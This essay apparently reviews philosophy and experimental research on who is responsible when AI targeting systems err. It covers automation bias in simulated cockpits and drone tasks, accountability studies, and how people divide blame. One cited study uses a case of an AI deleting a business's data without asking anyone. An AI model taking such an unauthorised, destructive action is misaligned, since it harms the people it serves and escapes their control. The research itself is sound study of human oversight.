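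Other writers try to locate the wrong in the decision to use the weapon. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that Sparrow's commander did have control, because he could have chosen not to activate the weapon, and nothing would have happened if he hadn't activated it. But this argument would also blame people who did nothing wrong. If a soldier on patrol murders a prisoner, the murder would not have happened if his sergeant had kept him in camp, but the sergeant is not to blame unless it was wrong to send him. Likewise, a commander is not to blame for activating a weapon unless that was a bad choice. Crootof gives a clearer example of a bad choice in *War Torts*, where someone recklessly sends an autonomous weapon into a city although it cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

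It is harder to judge whether a choice is bad when every option will kill some innocent people. Filler thinks it is wrong to use a system one does not understand, but also warns that refusing to use AI is not automatically innocent. Commanders who choose a more predictable human process, when a well-constrained AI system would be better at telling combatants from civilians, accept deaths they could have avoided. If the colonel's own analysts would have got 5% of targets wrong, and the strikes were worth making, then using the program was the better decision, and it is hard to see how the colonel could be to blame for it.

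Suppose a general had ordered the colonel to use the program. She could have refused, but soldiers must obey lawful orders, and an order to use an approved program will usually look lawful. Simpson even thinks commanders have a duty to follow a system's recommendations if their army knows that these achieve its objectives better and with less risk to troops and civilians. The colonel would then be wrong to refuse and, on the deployment argument, culpable for obeying, which can't be fair.

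The argument applies much better to the general. The colonel remains responsible for what the order left her to decide, such as which areas to exclude, how many checks to make and when to report a problem. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* makes the related point that the decision to launch an autonomous weapon should be seen in the context of all the decisions before it.

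False assurances weaken the case against a commander even more. In Matthias's account, the manual gives the user control only if the machine behaves as the manual describes. A commander who received a falsified error rate never had that control. Heather Roff (2022) thinks commanders of AI-enabled autonomous systems can't meet the standard of what they "should have known" and proposes judging whether they acted reasonably. She would also hold the officials who review weapons and validate their compliance accountable for due diligence, which she calls "acquisition accountability".

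Simpson similarly concludes that commanders who follow the guidance on appropriate use of decision-support systems are not to blame for the consequences, and that the people who authorised the system are the most likely to deserve blame. He applies this even when the system's recommendation looks ordinary, and accepts that commanders would also lose their claim to praise.

This argument goes too far in one respect, because a general approval can't account for what a commander learns during an operation. It would not excuse the colonel for continuing the attacks after a run of bad strikes. The officials may also be blameless if they tested the program honestly and the battlefield then changed.

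### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's reasoning about programmers and machines but think he overlooked an option. A sufficiently senior person, such as a president or general, could agree beforehand to take the blame or praise for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Accepting it would be a condition of holding the office, with the office's prestige as compensation. The signatory would be responsible for an atrocity even without any other causal link to it. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse using the robots, and they argue that nobody should deploy them if nobody is willing to sign.

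They acknowledge that scapegoating also assigns blame without a causal link. But they argue that their signatory is informed and volunteers, unlike a scapegoat, whom a community picks arbitrarily. They compare the signatory to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' actions as part of the job.

Consent can make it fair for a general to lose his post after a robot commits an atrocity, but it doesn't make him guilty of the atrocity. Similarly, a woman who guarantees a friend's loan fairly owes the money if the friend defaults, even though she has not defaulted herself. But if a court lets a man serve his brother's prison sentence, it punishes an innocent man, even if he volunteered. Champagne and Tonkens mention imprisonment as a possible penalty for the general, and his consent should not be enough to justify that. Nor would it give the victims' relatives all that Sparrow thinks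 they are owed, because they would learn who was answerable but not why the machine attacked.

The consent must also be genuine. Champagne and Tonkens say that people forced to sign would not be liable, and that whoever coerced them arguably would be. An officer who must sign or abandon a twenty-year career is under considerable pressure, though perhaps no more than with other conditions of command. False assurances undermine consent more clearly. A general who knows the error rate can agree to answer for errors of a kind he can foresee, but if the developer falsified the rate, he agreed to a different risk from the one he faced.

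The proposal is more convincing as a way to make senior people careful. A general who stands to lose his job has a strong reason to demand good tests, and he can refuse the system if the results are poor. Champagne and Tonkens would also let frontline soldiers record that they are using the robots unwillingly and do not accept partial responsibility. The colonel could record her objection, and the general would answer for the family's death. If colonels had to sign instead, they would take on the same liability with much less power to demand tests or refuse the system.

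### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) writes about people who absorb blame without agreeing to it. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system's failure and the technology keeps its reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

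Her oldest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and had cut corners on valve tests, but within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error".

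In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people aboard died. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on that aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

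Elish's most recent example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that automatic braking was disabled.

A defender of full responsibility can reply that the operators, pilots and safety driver in these accidents had real choices and made bad ones. Elish largely agrees. She writes that the operators' actions undoubtedly led to the accident at Three Mile Island and made it worse, and that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. The safety driver was looking down just before the impact, perhaps at the car's monitoring screen or her phone.

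Elish contrasts these accidents with those involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that they had received none. The technicians could not have known, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. This suggests that moral crumple zones form mainly around people who had some control, because they made mistakes that others can point to. These people deserve some of the blame, but can easily receive much more than their share.

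Elish's cases do not show how often human operators are blamed for the failures of automated systems. She chose famous accidents and drew heavily on press coverage, and the official reports on Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447 did describe faults in the systems. Her cases are better evidence of whom the press blames than of how employers and courts assign blame.

Sometimes the person approving a strike has no real choice. Simpson imagines a ship's defence system that must destroy 1,000 incoming drones within five seconds, while a sailor holds down a button to approve every shot. She is in the loop but has no time to judge any of them. Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for a mistaken shot, however convenient for the navy. Filler replies to arguments of this kind that people also exercise control when they design, authorise and constrain a system. That is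 true, and it is a reason to hold responsible whoever decided that the button gave enough control, rather than the sailor who pressed it.

The colonel had more control than the sailor, because she decided which checks to make. But she did not choose the program or set the error rate her army would tolerate. If her superiors relieve her without examining those decisions, she becomes a crumple zone for her superiors, although, unlike the pilots, she made no mistake.

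### Two colonels and one unlucky strike

In the next district, another colonel uses the same program with the same checks and also approves 35 strikes, none of which goes wrong. His superiors promote him, while the first colonel loses her command. If errors are independent, each colonel had about a 49% chance of getting through the month without one.

Philosophers call this problem moral luck, a term Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel used in a pair of 1976 papers. Nagel's example is a truck driver who neglects his brakes, can't stop when a child runs into the road, and kills the child. Had no child appeared, he would only have been a little careless. Most people blame the driver far more if he kills someone, which conflicts with the belief, also held by most people, that nobody should be blamed for things outside their control.

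If only control counts, the two colonels deserve the same treatment. Matthias would blame neither for the program's errors. Under the deployment argument, the army should clear both if the risk was reasonable and discipline both, including the one it has just promoted, if it was not. Kraska's rule makes both accountable, but in practice superiors are much more likely to question the one whose strike killed a family. Champagne and Tonkens openly accept that luck affects responsibility, since a person who gambles takes the praise as well as the blame. Their position is easier to defend for a general who signed than for two colonels who used the program their army gave them.

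The death is a good reason to investigate her first, because it may be a sign of carelessness. But once investigators establish that she took the same care as her neighbour, the death is no further evidence about her conduct. Superiors might still want to punish bad results, arguing that they can't inspect every decision and that fear of punishment keeps officers careful. But an officer who is already careful could avoid punishment only by approving fewer strikes, including fewer justified ones, or by concealing the strikes that went wrong, which would keep engineers from learning about the program's errors.

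Both colonels ran the same risk, but only one gave the order that killed the family. Williams describes a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and rightly feels something that a bystander would not. He called this agent-regret, and it is close to the "moral remainder" that Filler thinks commanders carry. It therefore falls to the colonel who gave that order, and not to her neighbour, to help find out what happened and to face the family's relatives if they want to meet her. She can do both without losing her command.

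## Experiments on whether operators catch a system's errors

The first colonel trained her staff in the program's known faults and demanded a second source for every strike. The doctrine of full responsibility assumes that such precautions work. It assumes that people who check a system's recommendations catch many of its errors, and that they check more carefully when they know they will answer for the result. Psychologists have tested both assumptions since the 1990s.

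### Students in simulated cockpits

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to overlook problems it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who did much of the early research, distinguished two types of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the aid raised no alarm. In a commission error, the operator follows the aid's recommendation although other information contradicts it.

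Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the computer could be wrong, but said the gauges and map never were.

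Each student faced 100 events, with the correct information on the screen the whole time. The computer failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

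On average, these students estimated the computer's reliability at between 81% and 82%, when it was actually 94%, so they expected more errors than it made. They could have detected each error by looking at the gauges or the map, but they often didn't look.

Students who used the computer still did better than those without it, responding correctly to about 89% of all events compared with 84%. But the computer alone was right on 88% of events, so the students supervising it hardly improved on its accuracy. They corrected between five and six of its 12 errors but got about five events wrong that it had handled correctly. An army that has an officer supervise software can't assume that the two together will be more accurate than the software alone.

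Skitka also investigated why people obey wrong instructions. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other engine is failing. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. Most chose whichever source was more reliable, and overall they showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flying task had probably failed to check the gauges at all, rather than weighing them and rejecting them. Designers could therefore help by putting conflicting evidence right beside a recommendation, but an officer who has only ninety seconds to go and find that evidence may still miss it.

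### Identifying aircraft and deciding whether to fire

Military versions of these experiments are more recent. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and randomly varied whether the suggestion was right.

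People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Participants with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after the AI's suggestion, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Participants who had got every practice question right changed their answers less often after AI advice (18% of the time) than those who had got every one wrong (more than 25%).

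These figures measure how much people rely on advice, not how often they miss errors, because a change to the right answer counts the same as a change to the wrong one. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, with two options each time. Many were therefore close to guessing, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart may be right to take advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment on people closer to those the doctrine applies to. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, did the same task. The study compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. It measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft's features against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer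 on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, and civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

This is the best evidence that future officers can resist bad advice from a machine, though it doesn't establish why. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. They were also far better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The gap in resisting bad advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that military training caused it.

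Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make undue distrust a much bigger problem than undue trust. That figure is doubtful. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but they counted 516 trials, nearly as many as the expected total with AI advice of any kind. That total is about 524, since 236 cadets each had five easy rounds with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer may have counted as rejecting correct advice.

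The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the young civilians. Armed forces want officers to respond to testing in this way, provided that the description is true. A falsified test report would probably mislead the cadets more than the civilians.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and then with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then came back without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had warned them that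 it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory experiment and 67% of the time in the online one. In the laboratory, 72% of their first answers were right, but when the robot disagreed, only 54% of their final answers were. Online, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance. Participants were somewhat less willing to change their minds if they had first identified civilians, so they did not treat the decision to kill as a formality.

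Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They could check its assessment only against a fading memory, and they weren't told after each round who had been right. Those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Participants who deferred had also been less confident initially, at about 50%, compared with 66% or 67% for those who kept their initial judgment.

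The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had nothing left to check. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two groups, though they differed in other ways too. An officer who sees only a program's conclusion and a confidence score is in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

### Does accountability make people check?

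In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), the engineer Mary Cummings, a former U.S. Navy pilot, argued that interfaces for military tasks such as missile targeting can act as a "moral buffer" between operators and the consequences of their decisions. She worried that such software could weaken the sense of responsibility on which checking depends. She did not test this in the article, but the results from Skitka's flying task are consistent with it. Students who felt that the computer had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both types, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. They reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

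If people check less because they feel less responsible, telling them they are responsible should make them check more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the most direct experimental test of the doctrine's assumption. They again used a simulated flight with an imperfect aid, and told some participants they would have to account for what they did. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not accountable.

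This supports the doctrine on an important point, since expecting to be held accountable can make people check the gauges. But the result depends on what they are accountable for. Superiors who judge an officer by the number of targets processed each day are also holding that officer accountable, and each check reduces that number.

The experiment also involved a much milder kind of accountability than a commander faces. Participants expected to explain themselves, but their careers were not at stake. Skitka and her co-authors understood accountability as pressure to consider more information and combine it in more complex ways. The results are therefore a good reason to make officers explain how they reached a decision, but they give much less support to relieving an officer of command for an error that no available check would have revealed.

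Few researchers have tried to repeat the result. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reviewed the research on people working with automation and found only two earlier studies of accountability, this one and *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017). Shah and Bliss gave 52 students a simulated combat identification task and an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The study is small, and both aids were wrong so often that participants had constant reminders to be careful, while people using a system that is wrong once in fifty times get far fewer.

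Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through simulated flights and held some of them accountable, which made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had also found less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

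Feeling accountable may have made these pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, commanders can more easily make people answerable than make them feel accountable. The researchers' instructions may also have had no effect simply because airline pilots already know that they answer for their passengers' lives. Army officers likewise hear from their first week of training that they are responsible for everything, so harsher punishment might not make them more vigilant.

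Wilkins tested whether accountability still works when nobody in authority is in the room, as in most real workplaces. He had 40 people play a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The two groups differed in how much they shared and in the player's and partner's individual scores, but not significantly in the combined score. Wilkins called the results inconclusive and noted that nobody knew how long such effects last, which is a serious gap for a doctrine that has to keep people alert through months of operations.

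Wilkins also cites Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability between people. They found that accountability usually helps most when people learn, before making a decision, that they will have to explain it, and when they don't know who will be listening. Commanders do learn in advance. But they often have a good idea of what their superiors want to hear, and a commander whose superiors want more strikes can prepare a justification without examining the target any more carefully.

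*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes part of people's overreliance on AI to badly designed incentives. Static incentives led participants to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. Dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI.

### Training, second checkers and better screens

Defenders of human control can object that many of these participants were novices using crude displays, whereas armed forces train their operators and can improve the interface. Skitka tested some of these remedies with 144 students, who flew the simulation either alone or in pairs. She told some that they could verify the computer's instructions and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

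Adding a second crew member, displaying a reminder on the screen and ordering people to verify did not significantly reduce either type of error. Students taught about the two types of error obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary training, but this teaching did not reduce omissions. According to Skitka, a companion study at NASA found that automation bias also persisted among pilots working in pairs, so professional experience does not eliminate the bias either.

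These results give headquarters reason to doubt that a second signature or a standing order to verify will catch a system's errors. The second crew member in Skitka's experiment also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a second officer has other work to do. The colonel's rule about a second source is better because it brings in new evidence instead of another person to look at the same screen, but it still depends on the source being independent. If the program and the analyst both rely on the same phone record, their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

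According to a review of research in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people can become less reliant on AI if they have to commit to an answer before they see its advice. Confidence scores and explanations don't reliably help, and can make overreliance worse. An officer who sees a score of 0.94 may therefore be no better at spotting an error than one who sees no score. But committing first is not enough, since Holbrook's participants always gave their own answer first and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed.

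*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published in 2024 by CSET at Georgetown University, attributes automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. It finds that interfaces contributed to the bias even among highly trained pilots. Whoever approves the interface therefore has some control over errors that will later look like the operator's own.

Armed forces can also let operators learn how a system behaves before they depend on it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 60 people worked with an AI teammate in a simulated surveillance and reconnaissance mission. Some read documentation about it first, some trained alongside it, and some had no preparation. The most useful information concerned how the AI made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than a human. People who had trained with it worked out much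 of this themselves, but they reported a weaker understanding of its internal processes and were more willing to take risks. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with practice. They studied how people get to know a system, which is only a first step towards catching its errors.

With current AI and a suitable task, people can do considerably better than Skitka's students. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The AI alone was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement. People who worked with the AI caught most of its mistakes, and its good advice helped them more than its bad advice hurt them. On most requirements, people and AI together did better than the AI alone. However,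 a reviewer can reread case documents, while a drone operator can rarely take a second look at a moving vehicle.

Training people to distrust AI also risks making them ignore correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found that under-reliance on AI was more common than over-reliance. It also cites judges who ignored helpful bail recommendations, and physicians who abandoned correct diagnoses because an AI suggested something else. An officer who rejects a correct warning that a building is full of civilians could do as much harm as one who accepts a false report that it is full of fighters.

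### From the laboratory to the headquarters

None of these experiments tested serving commanders using real weapons, or reproduced days without sleep, an enemy trying to deceive the system, or a general waiting for the strike. Real stakes might make officers more careful than students, but fatigue, fear and haste could just as easily make them less careful. Published accounts suggest that conditions can be very poor. In Gaza, reviews reportedly took only seconds, though other reporting disputes this. Among Patriot missile crews in 2003, usual practice favoured the automated settings.

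Errors were also much more common in the laboratory than armies would tolerate in the field. The AI's advice to the West Point cadets was wrong half the time, and Skitka's computer failed on 12 events in 100. People who see frequent errors have a reason to keep looking for them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors made by a more accurate system.

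Suppose again that a program nominates 1,000 targets a day and gets 20 wrong. About two of the 20 errors would get through if the reviewing officers followed wrong advice as rarely as the cadets did, and 13 would if they followed it as often as Skitka's students obeyed wrong instructions. Neither rate necessarily applies to a real headquarters, but the range is so wide that "a human approves every strike" is almost useless as a measure of safety. An army could measure its own rate by planting false nominations in exercises run at the pace it expects in war and counting how many its officers catch.

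That number would also matter when superiors decide whom to blame. If nine in ten trained officers catch a certain type of error, superiors have reason to ask why the tenth missed it. But if most officers miss it at the pace their headquarters demands, missing it is weak evidence of personal carelessness. Similarly, when staff are under standing orders to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to decisions in the upper ranks, not to the bias of the operator who obeyed.

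## Studies of whom people blame when a machine errs

After a wrongful strike, superiors, reporters and the public all judge how much of the fault belongs to the officer who approved it. The accidents Elish studied suggest that the nearest human gets more than a fair share, but real accidents differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much the machine's involvement affected the blame. Researchers try to avoid this problem with vignettes, short invented stories in which they can change one detail, such as whether a person or a program made the mistake, before asking people whom they blame.

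### Shared control of a car

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, used stories about cars that kill a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could override it. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake.

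When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. They also blamed the machine less when a human was monitoring it. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine driver's average blame rating was 68 when a second machine monitored it and 57 when a human did, although the driver had done the same thing in both cases. In the second study, with 382 participants, the machine's rating was 76 in a fully autonomous car and 60 in a car with a human monitor. These ratings combined blame for the car with blame for the car company.

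This is good experimental support for Elish's claim, because the human monitor is in much the same position as an officer who approves a program's wrong nomination. Adding the human didn't make the machine safer in these stories, but it reduced the blame on the machine and the company by 11 to 16 points. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to want a human in the loop even if that human never catches an error.

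The machine and the company still received a good deal of the blame. The difference between human and machine also disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

### A general and his pilot

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example of the bombed prisoners into an experiment. In their version, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system capable of making its own decisions. The 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how responsible the pilot and the general were.

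Participants did not balk at holding a robot morally responsible, though Sparrow expected people to. In the United States and Germany, the AI pilot's average rating was above the middle of the scale, and in Japan it was not significantly different from the middle. Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but they held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The average for pilot and general together was therefore about the same in both versions. In the United States and Germany, the general's rating was clearly above the middle only when he had sent the AI.

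The general had ordered an attack on a factory, and participants had no particular reason to think he expected a massacre. They still shifted some responsibility to him when there was no human pilot, much as the doctrine of full responsibility would. This looks like the opposite of a moral crumple zone because a senior officer took the extra blame, but with an AI pilot the general is also the nearest human in the story, so Elish could have predicted the same result. A version of the study with a lieutenant supervising the aircraft would help separate the two explanations. Kneer and Christen also did not ask about the manufacturer or the state, so we can't tell from their results whether people would have blamed either instead.

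Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excuse senior officers who work with an autonomous system, but their data show the opposite. Participants did hold the general who sent the AI less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself, and they assigned some of the responsibility to the AI, which cannot be held to account. Kneer and Christen also cite a study by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated to machines than when they delegated to people, so the shift of responsibility towards the superior may not be general.

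People may also find it easier to excuse a human than a machine. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) review research on life-and-death decisions and report that people think humans and machines should decide by the same norms, but judge them differently once they have decided. They argue that the best explanation is that people can imagine what the human went through, and so accept justifications for the human's decision that they don't accept for the machine's. An officer who had ninety seconds to choose between two terrible options might benefit from this, but one who approved a strike without looking at the video probably would not.

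The kind of harm also affects whom people blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) asked people how much they blamed medical AI systems, their developers and their users. Blame for developers depended more on whether the system discriminated, and blame for users more on whether the patient died, although a death also somewhat increased blame for the developer. If the same holds in war, a strike that kills a family would draw blame toward the officer. The system's ability to explain its decision made no detectable difference to how much people blamed it.

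### Blame for a machine that nobody can punish

Participants in most of these studies could blame the machine alone. An army can't do that, because it would have nobody to reprimand. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide fault when they must exclude the machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civil cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a system that deleted a business's data. Each participant judged two cases, dividing 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself.

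Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data without asking anyone, and did not separately blame the company because the company had no direct part in the deletion. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

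Three participants had initially divided the blame for a leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI could no longer take any blame, one added its 15% to the company's share. Another spread it in proportion, giving the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's from 40% to 30%.

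In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), the user, the victim or both were assigned more fault after the AI was taken off the list. Much of that increase is arithmetic, because redistributing the AI's share evenhandedly raises the others' shares. Only 26 of 95 verdicts (27%) gave the user or victim more than a proportional share, including 16 that gave the user more. Nguyen and colleagues also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some participants may simply have changed their minds.

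These results suggest that a crumple zone can form when the machine drops out, but only in a minority of cases. They don't show how people would treat a company and a user in other settings. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which, unlike in Awad's, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. They also cite Lima and colleagues, whose respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

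### How responsible cadets and officers feel

Feeling responsible is different from being blamed, and it may affect how carefully an officer acts. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Caspar and colleagues, 2025), military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. In the morally difficult cases the AI's input influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

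The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of making something happen, without asking about it directly. Psychologists often infer it from how short the delay seems between an action and its effect. By this implicit measure, their sense of agency rose in the morally difficult cases. An officer who later says the decision was partly the AI's may therefore still have felt, when she fired, that it was her own.

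The drop in reported responsibility is awkward for the doctrine, which holds an officer equally responsible with or without AI advice. But the experiment did not include a human adviser, and people might feel less responsible after advice from anyone. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human assistants, but measured their influence rather than how responsible people felt. For three months, 62 U.S. cadets worked with either a robot or a human assistant in a command-and-control exercise. They then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war.

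The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. A commander who follows bad advice from a human staff officer remains responsible for the decision, and equally persuasive advice from a machine seems no better an excuse.

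In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that AI labels made no detectable difference to the decisions of 81 Australian cadets about whether to shoot someone they saw on video.

Some people may choose to use AI partly because it makes them feel less responsible. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give to another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave less, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. If officers behave the same way, those who rely most on a targeting program may feel least responsible for its errors. However, the stakes in the game were tiny compared with those of a strike, and none of the participants had spent years learning that a commander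 answers for everything.

Feeling less responsible can also be reasonable. *Don't blame me* (2026) argues that it would be unreasonable to hold a human overseer morally responsible if the AI left them with only one suitable option and one unsuitable one. Simpson's sailor, who holds down a button while a thousand drones approach, has even less to decide. If her navy blames her anyway, she may suffer moral injury as well as harm to her career. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) says operators may suffer this injury when they take the blame for civilian deaths that they could not have caused without the technology.

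Serving officers mostly endorse the principle that a human must be held responsible. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks if humans stayed involved in decisions. Several wrote that responsibility for lethal force should always lie with a human. Some thought an AI could just as well give an order if there was practically no alternative to that order. By autumn 2025, most of the responses on whether to restrict AI to routine tasks favoured using it as widely as possible, partly on the grounds that restrictions would give an adversary the advantage.

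The Finnish officers thus wanted to use more AI and keep humans responsible, both of which are also commitments in the doctrine. But it is easier to agree that a human must be responsible than to say whether it should be the captain or the general, and the statements the officers rated did not cover that choice. Nor did they cover what should happen to an officer who had approved an error that nobody could have detected.

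American research has concentrated on trust. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI in strategic decisions more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. Lushenko predicts that leaders who followed AI recommendations into a failed war could face anything from censure to removal from command, but the officers made no such judgment. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports nearly a hundred officers' views on working with military AI, but cautions that its sample does not represent the U.S. armed forces.

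### From a vignette to a military inquiry
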